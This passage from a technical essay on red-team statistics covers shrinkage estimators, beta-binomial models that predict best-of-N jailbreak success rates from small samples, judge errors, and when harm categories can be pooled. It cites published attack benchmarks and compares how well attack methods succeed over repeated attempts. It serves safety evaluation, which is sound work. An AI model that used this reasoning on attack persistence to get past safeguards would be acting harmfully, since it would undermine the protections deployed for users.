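| Laplace | +12.9 | 7.0 | 14.6 | +2.9 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Pooled | +5.0 | 0 | 5.0 | −30.0 | 0 | 30.0 |
| Shrunken | +2.5 | 4.9 | 5.5 | −15.0 | 11.0 | 18.6 |

The pooled rate is the most accurate estimate when the true rate is 5% and the least accurate when it is 40%. Laplace smoothing does the reverse, and it is the most accurate at 40% only because that is close to 50%, the rate it pulls estimates toward. The shrunken estimate ranks second in both cases. It is more accurate than the raw rate for true rates between about 1% and 49%, and more accurate than Laplace smoothing for those below about 34%. The pooled rate is more accurate than the shrunken estimate between about 5% and 20%, where the cell's true rate is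 so close to the average that its own five attempts add mostly noise.

A team doesn't know which kind of cell it has, so the average over the grid matters too. Suppose six of every seven cells have a true rate of 5% and the seventh has 40%. The average rate is then 10%, σ² is 0.075 and τ² is 0.015. The ratio of σ² to τ² is 5, which is both the best strength and the break-even count. Over the whole grid, the typical error is 12.2 points for the raw rate, 12.2 for the pooled rate, 14.8 for Laplace smoothing and 8.7 for the shrunken estimate.

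A rough idea of how much the cells differ is enough to choose a strength that gets most of the benefit. Halving the strength from 5 to 2.5 or doubling it to 10 raises the typical error from 8.7 to 9.1 points. A strength of 0.5 or 50, wrong by a factor of ten, raises it to 11.2 points, which is still lower than the error of either the raw or the pooled rate in this grid.

### James, Stein and eighteen baseball players

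So far the argument has relied on knowing the spread between cells. In 1956 the statistician Charles Stein showed that combining estimates can help without such knowledge, and in 1961 he and Willard James published a simple formula for doing it. Suppose there are J unknown values, each with one normally distributed measurement Xᵢ whose variance is 1. Choose any centre c, and let S be the sum of the squared distances (Xᵢ − c)². The James-Stein estimate of the i-th value is

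c + [1 − (J − 2)/S] × (Xᵢ − c).

Using the measurements unadjusted gives an expected total squared error of J. With three or more values, the James-Stein estimates have a lower expected total, whatever the true values and the centre the analyst picked. If every true value equals the centre, their expected total is 2.

This is surprising because the values don't need to have anything to do with one another. The formula works because S measures how poorly the centre fits the measurements. The farther they are from the centre, the larger S is and the less the estimates move towards it, so a badly chosen centre does little damage. The fraction (J − 2)/S estimates 1/(1 + τ²), which is the best weight on the centre when the sampling variance is 1.

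Statisticians were slow to use the result. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, list several objections, including John Tukey's remark that the method wouldn't reduce errors by more than 10% in practice. They replied by using 18 baseball players' first 45 turns at bat in 1970 to predict each player's batting average (hits per turn at bat) for the rest of the season. They transformed the averages so that each had a sampling variance of about 1, and used the players' mean as the centre. Estimating the centre from the data changes J − 2 to J − 3.

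The formula moved every player's estimate 79% of the way to the mean, which is roughly the effect of adding 170 imaginary turns at bat, at the mean rate, to the 45 real ones. The total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01, and the estimates improved for 15 of the 18 players. Attack success rates can vary much more than professional players' batting averages, so a red team shouldn't expect to shrink its estimates this far. But the example shows that the gains can be large.

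Zeng and colleagues point out that the guarantee applies to normally distributed measurements, so it doesn't carry over to counts of successes, where each attempt is scored one or zero. They keep the principle and calculate the weight from the variances observed in each batch of training data, typically 64 questions with four responses each. They report a steadier training signal and better benchmark results than with separate averages for each question. *Designing Instance-Level Sampling Schedules via REINFORCE with James-Stein Shrinkage* (2025) also weighs the variance within each context against the variance between contexts.

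These training results are encouraging, but a biased estimate does less harm in training than in a red-team report. Zeng and colleagues subtract their estimate from every score, and they prove that the resulting training signal is correct on average even if the estimate is biased, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the response being scored. A red team reports the estimate itself, so any bias in it carries over to the reported attack success rate.

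### How shrinkage can hide the dangerous cell

James and Stein's result is about total error. For a single value, the shrunken estimate can have an expected squared error up to J/4 times that of the raw measurement, and the value farthest from the rest is most at risk. Efron and Morris deliberately included such a case in their sample, the exceptionally good hitter Roberto Clemente, who averaged .400 over his first 45 at-bats. Shrinkage cut this to .290, and he hit .346 over the rest of the season. The shrunken estimate was slightly less accurate than the raw one, and it made an outstanding player look only a little better than average.

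Shrinkage tends to underestimate the success rate of an unusually effective attack, as it did Clemente's batting average. For the cells with a true rate of 40% in the example above, the shrunken estimate averages 25%. It is at least 40% only if four or more of the five attempts succeed, which happens 9% of the time, while the raw rate is at least 40% about two times in three. Total squared error counts a 15-point underestimate the same as a 15-point overestimate, but a developer deciding whether to release a model would probably worry much more about the underestimate.

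This does harm when a reader takes a shrunken estimate as the true rate or compares it with a limit meant for true rates. It doesn't affect a planner that picks the highest estimate among cells with equal numbers of attempts, because shrinkage towards one centre, like Laplace smoothing, doesn't reorder them. A team that flags risky cells can also lower its limit to compensate. Two successes in five attempts is 40% raw and 25% shrunken, so a limit of 25% on the shrunken scale flags the same cells as a limit of 40% on the raw scale.

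When the numbers of attempts differ, shrinkage changes the order, often for the better. Efron and Morris also studied toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city that ranked first before shrinkage had 29% more infections than its residents' ages would predict, with a standard error of 30 points. Shrinkage cut its excess to 3.5%, and it dropped to twelfth place. The second city had an excess of 21%, with a standard error of only 4 points. Shrinkage cut that excess to 19%, and the city moved into first place.

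A chain like EvoSteer's can reduce the harm by choosing a closer centre. If two of five attempts succeed in a cell whose category has a rate of 28.2%, a strength of 5 gives an estimate of 34%, compared with 25% if the centre is the overall rate of 10%. This helps when the dangerous cell belongs to a weak category. It doesn't help with a single weak spot in a category the model otherwise defends well, which is the kind of weakness a pooled report is most likely to miss.

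### Limiting how far an estimate can move

Efron and Morris's "limited-translation" estimator shrinks as usual but never moves an estimate more than a set distance from its raw value. In the baseball data, one version set the limit at 0.68 standard deviations. This lowered the highest possible expected squared error for any one player from 4.60 to 1.52, compared with 1 for the raw average, and kept 80% of the expected reduction in total error. Clemente's estimate became .351, close to his actual .346.

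The limit doesn't always help. Thurman Munson had an average of .178 after 45 turns at bat and hit .316 over the rest of the season. Full shrinkage raised his estimate to .244, but the limit kept it to .218. For these 18 players, the limit of 0.68 made the total squared error about 16% higher than under full shrinkage, while a somewhat looser limit made it about 10% lower. One set of players isn't enough to show which limit is best.

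*Multivariate limited translation empirical Bayes estimators* (2010) extends the same compromise and finds that it outperforms ordinary shrinkage when one observation is far from the average.

The next table applies the idea to the earlier cell with five attempts, a pooled rate of 10% and a strength of 5. The limited estimate may move at most 10 percentage points from the raw rate, so five successes in five attempts gives 90% instead of the 55% that full shrinkage gives. The figures are typical errors in percentage points:

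| Estimate | True rate 5% | True rate 40% | True rate 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 9.7 | 21.9 | 17.9 |
| Shrunken | 5.5 | 18.6 | 36.1 |
| Shrunken, moved by at most 10 points | 6.0 | 20.2 | 20.4 |

At a true rate of 80%, where full shrinkage is badly wrong, the limit removes most of the error that shrinkage causes, and it adds only half a point of error at 5%. At 40%, it halves the average shortfall from 15 points to 7.5, but the typical error grows slightly because the estimate keeps more of the noise from five attempts. A team that fears understating a risk might accept the slightly larger error.

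Since understating a rate is the greater worry, a red team could limit only how far shrinkage lowers an estimate. In the baseball data, this would give Clemente .351 and leave Munson at .244, the better of his two shrunken estimates. The estimates would then be too high on average, so they shouldn't be added up or averaged to describe the model as a whole. That figure should still come from the pooled count.

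Whichever limit a team uses, it takes effect in the cells whose own results differ most from the rest of the grid, and those cells are good places to run the next attempts. In a cell with a true rate of 40%, five more attempts would reduce the average shortfall under full shrinkage from 15 points to 10 and make the raw rate less noisy.

Sometimes the team already knows that an attack is unusually strong before seeing its results. Such an attack needs its own centre, and the limit on shrinkage is then left for attacks whose results are unexpectedly extreme. Efron and Morris similarly knew from earlier seasons that Clemente was exceptional, so he was not exchangeable with the other 17 players.

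## Best-of-N risk estimation: a prior fitted to the data

EvoSteer's designers chose the strengths of their priors by hand. A team with counts from many cells can instead fit both the centre and the strength of a prior to those counts. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this to estimate the risk from a persistent attacker, who may try each harmful request N times and needs only one success. Measuring ASR@1000 directly takes at least 1,000 attempts per request, but they predict it from 100 or fewer.

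### Fitting the prior to the counts

The model treats each harmful request, or query, as a cell with its own success rate.

1. Each query has a fixed success probability θ, which comes from a Beta(α, β) distribution shared by all the queries.
2. Given θ, the attempts on a query are independent, so the number of successes s in n attempts follows a binomial distribution.
3. Nobody observes θ, so the model averages the binomial probability over every value θ could take. The result is the beta-binomial distribution.
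4. A computer multiplies the probabilities of all the queries' counts and searches for the α and β that make the product largest. This is maximum likelihood.

The probability in step 3 is

P(s) = [n!/(s!(n − s)!)] × B(s + α, n − s + β)/B(α, β),

where B(x, y) is the integral of t^(x−1) (1 − t)^(y−1) from 0 to 1. Queries with different numbers of attempts need no special treatment, because each one enters with its own n.

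The beta-binomial formula accounts for sampling noise in the queries' raw rates. Fitting a Beta distribution directly to those rates would be simpler, but the noise would make the prior too weak.

Laplace's rule fixes the prior before anyone sees the data, whereas this method fits it to the pooled counts. The statistician Herbert Robbins named this approach "empirical Bayes" in 1956. One of his formulas, for counts of rare events, has the same form as the Good-Turing estimate. *DIAG* (2026), which scores mathematics topics for training a model, takes only the prior's mean from the pooled rate, and the analyst chooses its strength.

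Suppose the fit gives Beta(0.5, 4.5), with a mean of 10% and a strength of five attempts. A query with no successes in five attempts then has an estimated success rate of 0.5/10, or 5%, compared with 14% under Laplace's rule.

### From one attempt to N attempts

On a query with success probability θ, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − θ)^N. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives

[1/B(α, β)] × ∫₀¹ (1 − θ)^N θ^(α−1) (1 − θ)^(β−1) dθ = B(α, β + N)/B(α, β),

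since the extra factor only adds N to the second exponent. Therefore

ASR@N = 1 − B(α, β + N)/B(α, β).

The ratio is also a product of N simple fractions:

[β/(α + β)] × [(β + 1)/(α + β + 1)] × … × [(β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1)].

Each fraction is the probability that the next attempt fails when all the earlier ones have failed. Under Beta(0.5, 4.5), the first attempt succeeds 10% of the time. The next attempt's chance of success falls to 8.3% after one failure and 3.6% after nine, because the queries with nine failures and no successes are mostly hard ones. Multiplying the ten failure probabilities gives 55%, so ASR@10 is about 45%.

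A team that gave every query the pooled rate of 10% would estimate ASR@10 as 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. The pooled rate is correct for one attempt, but using it for ten overestimates ASR by 20 points. For a given average rate, ASR@N is highest when all queries have the same rate. When rates differ, many of the successes are repeats on easy queries, which don't raise ASR@N.

Laplace's uniform prior (α = β = 1) does even worse. The formula then gives N/(N + 1), so the estimated ASR@10 would be 91% before any attempts.

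For large N there is a shorter formula. Writing B in terms of the gamma function Γ, which extends factorials to fractions, gives

B(α, β + N)/B(α, β) = [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N)/Γ(α + β + N)].

The last ratio approaches N^(−α) as N grows, so

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α).

The share of queries still unbroken therefore shrinks as a power of N, at a rate set by α. With α = 0.5, ten times as many attempts cut the share by a factor of about 3.2. With a smaller α, more queries have a per-attempt success rate near zero, and these take more attempts to break.

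This approximation can be poor when N is small. For Beta(0.5, 4.5), it gives 35% at N = 10 instead of the exact 45%, although at N = 100 it is within half a percentage point. Feng and colleagues say that the error is below about one percentage point from N = 20 onwards if α is below 1 and β is below 2, and that common attacks often fall in this range, but only two of their twelve fits do. In the fit with the largest β (α = 0.54 and β = 16.16), the approximation gives an ASR@20 of 12% instead of the exact 36%. They also offer a correction, which replaces N with N + β + (α − 1)/2 and removes nearly all of the error in both examples.

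### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

The experiments used 159 queries from HarmBench, three automated attack methods, two target models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. For each of the twelve combinations of attack, target model and judge, the researchers made 10,000 attempts per query to measure ASR@N directly. They then drew a small random sample of those attempts, predicted ASR@N from the sample alone, and repeated this five times. The paper's headline figure of 100 samples is per query, so each prediction used 15,900 attempts.

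Their preferred estimator starts from ASR@n, the share of queries that yielded at least once in n attempts. Comparing the large-N formula at N and at n cancels the factor with the gamma functions:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

If attacks have succeeded on 75% of queries within 100 attempts and α is 0.37, the predicted ASR@1000 is 1 − 0.25 × 0.1^0.37, or 89%. The prediction starts from a measured success rate, so a poorly fitting Beta distribution causes less error. The paper's confidence interval for this estimator accounts only for uncertainty in α and treats the measured ASR@n as exact, so it is probably too narrow.

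The baseline calculates 1 − (1 − s/n)^N from each query's raw success rate, s/n, and averages the results. A query with no successes in 100 attempts therefore contributes zero, however large N is. But a query with a true success rate of 0.2% has an 82% chance of no successes in 100 attempts and an 86% chance of at least one in 1,000.

The table shows five of the twelve combinations:

| Attack method | Target | Judge | Actual ASR@1000 | Baseline | Fitted prior |
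|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | GPT-4.1-mini | HarmBench classifier | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| Text Augmentation | GPT-4.1-mini | HarmBench classifier | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Text Augmentation | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 88.6% | 67.0% | 82.5% |
| Text Augmentation | Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench classifier | 97.6% | 81.1% | 96.4% |
| Text Augmentation | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4.1-mini | 88.0% | 65.4% | 88.9% |

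Over all twelve predictions, the average absolute error was 1.66 points with the fitted prior and 12.04 with the baseline. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 for the fitted prior, but 1.66 matches the detailed results.) Nine of the twelve predictions were too low, and the researchers acknowledge a general tendency to underestimate, which is worse for a red team than overestimating.

An attack's single-attempt success rate can be a poor guide to its success over many attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, with the HarmBench classifier as judge, ADV-LLM has a fitted average single-attempt rate of 27%, compared with 15% for Text Augmentation. But by 15 attempts Text Augmentation is ahead, and at 1,000 it leads by 17 percentage points. ADV-LLM has a lower α (0.16, compared with 0.37) and succeeds easily on some queries but almost never on many others.

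The formula can also be solved for the number of attempts an attacker needs to succeed on 95% of queries. From 200 attempts per query, the researchers predicted 466, 382 and 197 for three combinations, and the actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223. The third prediction required almost no extrapolation, because the sample already had 200 attempts per query. Errors in α matter more here than when predicting the success rate, because the calculation raises a ratio to the power 1/α.

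Raw-rate extrapolation is an easy baseline to beat. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) had already compared the same beta-binomial model with stronger baselines on harmful requests, mathematics problems and programming problems. One common method extends a straight line fitted to the success curve on logarithmic scales. The points on that curve all come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and the line often predicted success rates above 100%. Another method sorts the raw rates into bins before fitting a Beta distribution, and it consistently underestimated success rates at large N. The beta-binomial fit came closest to the actual rates on all three kinds of task. Two research groups have therefore found that it works well, though both studied attempts that weren't informed by earlier results. Kazdan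 and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who revise each attempt after seeing the last result.

### False alarms add up

The "actual" ASR@1000 comes from the judge's verdicts on many attempts, so it includes the judge's mistakes. One false alarm marks a query as broken. If a judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 failed attempts, and these errors are independent, it will mark 63% of unbreakable queries as broken within 1,000 attempts. The same error rate would add at most 0.1 percentage points to a single-attempt ASR.

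The choice of judge can matter more than prediction error. For Text Augmentation against Llama, ASR@1000 differed by almost ten points between the two judges, while the model predicted each figure to within about a point. Accurately predicting a judge's ASR may not accurately predict harm. Before publishing an ASR@1000, a team should have people check the recorded successes on queries that had only one or two.

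### Same average and spread, different risk

A Beta distribution gives no probability to a rate of exactly zero, so under the model every query yields eventually. Some queries may really be unbreakable for a given attack, for instance because a filter always blocks them. Feng and colleagues describe a zero-inflated version of the model for this case, in which a share π of queries has a rate of zero and the rest follow a Beta distribution:

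ASR@N = (1 − π) × [1 − B(α, β + N)/B(α, β)].

This levels off at 1 − π instead of rising to 100%. The experiments described above use the ordinary Beta distribution.

The difference can be very hard to see in small samples. The last three rows of this table describe sets of queries with the same average rate, 10%, and the same variance between queries:

| True rates of the queries | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 | ASR@1000 |
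|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10% | 10% | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| Beta(0.5, 4.5) | 10% | 45% | 80% | 93% |
| 30% of queries at zero, the rest Beta(1, 6) | 10% | 44% | 66% | 70% |
| Six in seven at 5%, one in seven at 40% | 10% | 49% | 99% | 100% |

With two attempts per query, those three sets would have the same proportions of queries with zero, one and two successes. Even with five attempts, 67% to 68% of queries in each set would have no success. Telling the ordinary Beta set from the one with unbreakable queries would take several thousand queries at five attempts each, even though their ASR@1000 differs by 23 points.

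The same fitted prior can therefore work well for shrinking each query's own rate but poorly for estimating ASR@100. The average and variance determine how far to shrink each rate, so Beta(0.5, 4.5) would give the right amount of shrinkage for any of the three sets. ASR@100 depends on how many queries have rates near zero, and five attempts per query give little information about that number.

Success rates in real attack data can have more than one peak. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, ran 384 attacks 50 times each, with GPT-4o as the attack generator, the target and the judge. The success rates had one peak near zero, with further attacks higher up the scale. A single Beta distribution can peak in the middle or pile up at one or both ends, but it can't combine a pile near zero with a separate peak at, say, 60%.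 Freenor and colleagues suggest a mixture with one Beta distribution for each peak. Counting peaks by eye is risky because chance can create peaks or blur real ones. With 50 attempts, a raw rate near 50% has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points.

Feng and colleagues tested whether the Beta assumption fitted their own counts. Nine of the twelve combinations passed. The other three tended to have too many queries with success rates near 0% or 100%. As the researchers point out, their predictions remained competitive even there. But the average error in those three was 2.9 points, compared with 1.2 in the nine that passed, and one of the three had the largest error of all, 6 points.

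The same misfit occurs outside AI. In *Zero & N-inflated overdispersed binomial models for sum-constrained Poisson count processes* (2014), a beta-binomial model of 53,680 families with eight children predicted 190 families without a boy and 302 without a girl, but the actual numbers were 215 and 342. Adding probability to these two outcomes changed the predictions to 219 and 343.

A more flexible prior needs more attempts per query. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) fits mixtures of up to four Beta distributions to mathematics and science benchmarks. A mixture of H Beta distributions has 3H − 1 parameters, two for each distribution and H − 1 for their shares. With m attempts per query, the distribution of the counts depends only on the averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θ^m, so the counts can determine at most m parameters. Five attempts per query therefore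 allow at most two Beta distributions, and the zero-inflated model, which has three parameters, needs at least three attempts.

Tironi and colleagues chose H using a standard criterion that rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. In 95% of fits, this gave a single Beta distribution. That isn't strong evidence for a single hump, because most of their benchmarks had only 30 to 53 tasks. On the benchmark with 3,600 questions, all fits with five attempts per question used a single distribution, but 75% of fits with 35 or more attempts used at least two.

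### How many queries the fit needs

The number of queries limits how precisely the prior can be estimated, because each query's success rate is only one draw from it. In simulations with 159 queries, Feng and colleagues found that 50 attempts per query gave estimates of α and β almost as precise as 1,000 did. The variance of both estimates fell in inverse proportion to the number of queries. With 10,000 attempts in total, they estimated α most precisely by making about ten attempts on each of 1,000 queries.

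In the real data, using fewer queries raised the error moderately. The average prediction error was 1.7 points with all 159 queries, 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40. Cutting the attempts raised the error less than one might expect. With about 800 attempts in total, the error was 3.4 points for five attempts on each of 159 queries, 3.0 for ten on each of 80, and 3.5 for 20 on each of 40. These differences are too small to favour one split over another. (The paper labels this budget as about 8,000, but multiplying queries by attempts gives about 800.)

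With very few queries, the fit can fail altogether. For example, if ten queries have rates drawn from Beta(0.5, 4.5) and each gets five attempts, then about a quarter of the time there will be at least one success but no query will have more than one. Successes spread that evenly give no evidence that the queries differ, so the best-fitting prior has infinite strength. It gives every query the pooled rate and makes ASR@N rise as fast as possible for that rate. A red team that divides its results only into ten harm categories has just as few rates to fit, and would do better to choose the prior's strength from earlier tests.

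Tironi and colleagues quantified the uncertainty in a less extreme case, a benchmark with 30 tasks and five attempts on each. Their 95% intervals for the chance of at least one success in 60 attempts were 25 percentage points wide on average. For all 20 models they tested, the interval contained the value measured from 80 attempts. The intervals are wide partly because they describe the larger population of similar tasks, not just the 30 in the benchmark.

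Rare successes make the fit even harder. *A beta-binomial model respecting randomization* (2026), a simulation study of how to combine medical trials, finds the largest bias where events are rarest and more trials have none. In one scenario with an event rate of 2%, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 91% to 93% of the time. Attack data on a well-defended model are much like this, because most queries have no successful attempts.

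A team that can make N attempts per query can estimate ASR@N without the fitted prior. For a query with s successes in n attempts, it can calculate the chance that N of those attempts, picked at random, include at least one success. The average of these chances over the queries is an unbiased estimate of ASR@N, whatever the distribution of success rates. Tironi and colleagues found this estimate more accurate than the fitted mixture whenever n was at least N, and they recommend the mixture only for N larger than n and for intervals.

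When a team can't make N attempts per query, it can still choose how to distribute the attempts it has. Kazdan and colleagues always test the query with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the one with the fewest attempts. Easy queries soon stop being selected, so most attempts go to the queries with success rates near zero, which determine ASR@N. The rule uses only recorded results, so it doesn't bias the likelihood, for the same reason that RedTWIZ's planner left the posterior unchanged. In simulations, it clearly beat an even split when a few queries were much harder than the rest, and did about as well or better in the other cases. Kazdan and colleagues couldn't isolate its benefit on real data. When Feng and colleagues varied the number of attempts per query at random around the same average, however, their predictions got worse.

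## 2,622 attacks in twelve categories: when categories can be pooled

A prior fitted to many queries helps only if results on some queries help predict results on others, and the same is true of harm categories. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, found that a model's behaviour in one category predicts its ASR in the others fairly well. However, this doesn't justify using one pooled rate for all the categories.

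### Predicting a model's ASR from another category

The group sent 2,622 prompts from an existing benchmark to 82 models, and 79 of them gave complete results. Eleven of the twelve categories contain harmful requests. The largest of these is violence, with 443 prompts, and the smallest is drug manufacturing, with 88. The twelfth category is a control of 254 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so only 2,368 of the prompts are attacks.

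1. Draw 70 prompts from a source category and convert each model's responses into lists of numbers, so that similar responses get similar numbers.
2. Place the models on a map, where two models are close together if they responded alike.
3. Predict a model's ASR in a target category by averaging the ASRs of its five nearest neighbours in that target category.

Whichever category supplied the prompts, the predictions had a smaller average error than using the mean ASR of all models as the estimate. For most source categories, they also beat the mean for models from the same provider. Adult content was the best source under both of the study's judges, and cybercrime and intrusion was the worst under the main judge, which looks for refusal phrases. The harmless control ranked near the middle, and Helm and colleagues suggest that the map captures a model's general way of responding rather than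 its weaknesses in particular categories. They report the errors only in a chart, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the gaps.

Step 3 uses the neighbours' results in the target category, so the prediction reflects that category's usual ASR. Suppose every model's ASR is 30 points higher for cybercrime than for adult content. A model with a 10% ASR in adult content will have neighbours with about 10% there and 40% in cybercrime, and the method will correctly predict 40%. Pooling the two categories equally would give 25%, which is 15 points off for each.

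A model's true ASR may also vary little between categories. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) compares models' ASRs over five harm categories. Most pairs of small models have similar profiles, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.97, but Phi-3.5-mini's correlations with other models run from −0.30 to 0.53. Its ASRs all lie between 19% and 30%. If each comes from the study's 80 prompts per category, five categories with the same true rate near 25% would typically give measured ASRs spread over about 11 points by chance alone. Phi's correlations may be low because its true rates barely differ, in which case pooling its categories would do little harm.

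Helm and colleagues' results do support borrowing from similar models within a category. To predict a new model's overall ASR, they also blended its raw rate on prompts drawn from all categories with its neighbours' average. Cross-validation gave the raw rate a weight of 11% with one prompt and 73% with 50, which correspond to strengths of about 8 and 18 attempts in the shrinkage formula. Compared with the raw rate alone, the blend reduced the average error by 4.9 percentage points with five prompts but by only 0.2 points with 50.

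### Exchangeable cells can have different rates

Cells are exchangeable if swapping their labels before the attempts would not change what anyone expects. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) gives the example of a clinical trial in several hospitals that all use the same treatment. The hospitals may have different success rates, but they are exchangeable if nobody can tell beforehand which will do better. If they use different doses, they are no longer exchangeable, and the analyst should expect similar rates only from hospitals with similar doses.

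If a red team knows that the developer concentrated safety training on weapons, that category needs its own centre, just as an attack known to be strong does.

Exchangeability justifies shrinkage, and the spread of the true rates, τ, determines how much to shrink. *Using phase II data for the analysis of phase III studies* (2016) describes complete pooling (τ = 0) and separate estimates (τ = ∞) as the two extremes. Counts can show whether the rates differ, by how much, and whether borrowing from other cells improves predictions, but they can't prove that cells are exchangeable, because that depends on what people knew before seeing the counts.

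### Three checks on eleven hazards

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) provide enough data to try this in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They ran 24 harmful prompts from each of eleven hazard categories on eight models, first unchanged and then under eleven attacks. The published rates for the unchanged prompts match whole counts out of 192 (24 prompts times eight models).

| Hazard | Unsafe responses, unchanged prompts | Rate, unchanged | Rate under attack |
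|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 3/192 | 1.6% | 16.7% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 7/192 | 3.6% | 17.9% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 10/192 | 5.2% | 14.8% |
| Sex-related crimes | 14/192 | 7.3% | 16.9% |
| Non-violent crimes | 17/192 | 8.9% | 20.5% |
| Defamation | 22/192 | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Intellectual property | 27/192 | 14.1% | 22.7% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 27/192 | 14.1% | 16.1% |
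| Hate | 34/192 | 17.7% | 21.8% |
| Privacy | 34/192 | 17.7% | 20.6% |
| Sexual content | 39/192 | 20.3% | 17.7% |

A homogeneity test asks whether chance alone could explain the differences. With a pooled rate p, it calculates

X² = Σ (sᵢ − nᵢp)² / [nᵢp(1 − p)].

If all eleven true rates were equal, X² would average about 10 and exceed 18.3 5% of the time. For the unchanged prompts, X² is 76, so if the results are independent, the rates clearly differ.

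A moment estimate measures how much they differ, by subtracting the sampling noise from the variance of the raw rates:

τ² ≈ (variance of the raw rates) − (average of rᵢ(1 − rᵢ)/(nᵢ − 1)),

where rᵢ is a category's raw rate. The raw rates for unchanged prompts have a standard deviation of 6.3 percentage points. Removing the noise gives a τ of 5.8 points, which corresponds to a strength of about 28 attempts by the formula σ²/τ². Eleven categories don't determine this very precisely. If the true rates are roughly normally distributed, a 95% interval for τ runs from about 4 to 11 points, and the strength could be anywhere from 8 to 70.

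Held-out prediction can test whether to pool at all, as well as set the minimum count for backoff. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (2024) held out about 20% of its records. Partial pooling gave those records a higher likelihood than complete pooling or separate estimates for each college.

These checks can seem to disagree. Suppose a team makes ten attempts in each of eleven categories that differ as much as Maple and colleagues' do. The typical error would be 9.8 percentage points for the raw rates, 5.8 for an accurately known pooled rate, and 5.0 for the best blend of the two. Pooling would improve the estimates even though the true rates are certainly unequal.

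The hazards differ much less under attack. If every prompt ran under every attack, each rate comes from about 2,100 results, and the moment estimate of τ is only 2.4 points. Yet X² rises to about 90 because the sample is much larger. The test measures the strength of the evidence for a difference, which depends on both the number of attempts and the size of the difference.

All these figures treat the results as independent, although eight models answered the same 24 prompts. If the models' results on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the 192 results carry as much information as about 62 independent ones, and the estimate of τ for unchanged prompts falls from 5.8 to 4.9 points. If all the models always agreed, there would be only 24 independent results per hazard, and the estimate would be zero. The apparent differences between hazards could then be due to which prompts the team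 happened to choose. Maple and colleagues caution that the prompts aren't a random sample of each hazard.

Judge errors can also make categories look alike. If the judge has the same error rates in two categories, the expected difference between their observed rates is the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR. Among responses labelled by people, the benchmark's judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones, which would shrink every difference by more than half. But these error rates can't hold for the whole benchmark, because the judge would then flag at least 37.9% of responses in every hazard, and the highest rate in the table is 22.7%. We therefore can't tell from these figures how much of the similarity under attack comes from the judge.

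### Why small samples rarely reveal a difference

Five attempts per category are usually too few to distinguish a true rate of 5% from one of 40%. Fisher's exact test, the standard test for comparing two small counts, gives a significant result at the 5% level only if the results are at least as extreme as no successes in one category and four in the other, which happens about 7% of the time. A team would need roughly 20 to 30 attempts per category for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

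A team that pools categories unless a test finds a significant difference would therefore pool these two 93% of the time. The pooled rate would average 22.5%. If the team always pooled them, the typical error would be 21 points for each category. With raw rates, it would be 10 points for the safer category and 22 for the other, so pooling would make the safer category's estimate much worse and barely improve the other's.

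More categories don't help much in detecting unequal rates if each has only a few attempts. Detection depends on repeated attempts within a category, because when rates differ, two attempts in the same category agree more often than two in different categories. With one attempt per category, X² is the same for every arrangement of a given number of successes. With three attempts in each of twelve categories, there are 36 same-category pairs. Suppose the average true rate is 10%. Both attempts in a pair succeed 1% of the time if all rates are equal, and 2% of the time if the rates have a standard deviation of 10 points. The expected number of double successes is therefore 0.36 or 0.72, so the team will probably see none or one either way. With twelve attempts per category, there are 792 pairs, and the expected numbers are 7.9 and 15.8.

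The usual cutoffs for X² are also unreliable when the expected counts are this small. Randomly shuffling the successes among all the attempts many times gives a valid cutoff but doesn't make the test more sensitive.

The moment estimate is also limited by the shortage of data. It is often negative in sparse tables, and analysts then set it to zero, which pools the categories completely. Medical statisticians have the same shortage in basket trials, which test one treatment on several groups of patients. In simulations for *Robust Bayesian hierarchical models for basket trials* (2025), the smaller samples held too little information to guide how much each group's estimate should draw on data from the others. A red team with too little data should take τ from earlier tests with more attempts, or try several plausible values and report whether they change the conclusion.

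### Pooling similar categories, attacks or targets

A team that can't justify pooling every category may still be able to pool some of them. It should base the groups on something other than the results, since categories grouped because their rates happen to be close will always look poolable.

The MLCommons judging rules suggest one such grouping. In five hazards (hate, defamation, intellectual property, privacy and sexual content), the text itself is harmful, while in most of the others the harm comes from what the text helps someone do. For the unchanged prompts, the pooled rate is 16.2% for the first five and 6.8% for the other six. The moment estimate of τ falls from 5.8 points over all eleven hazards to 2.2 within the five and 4.0 within the six. In the homogeneity test, the rates do not differ significantly among the five but still do among the six, where suicide and self-harm stands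 out at 14.1%.

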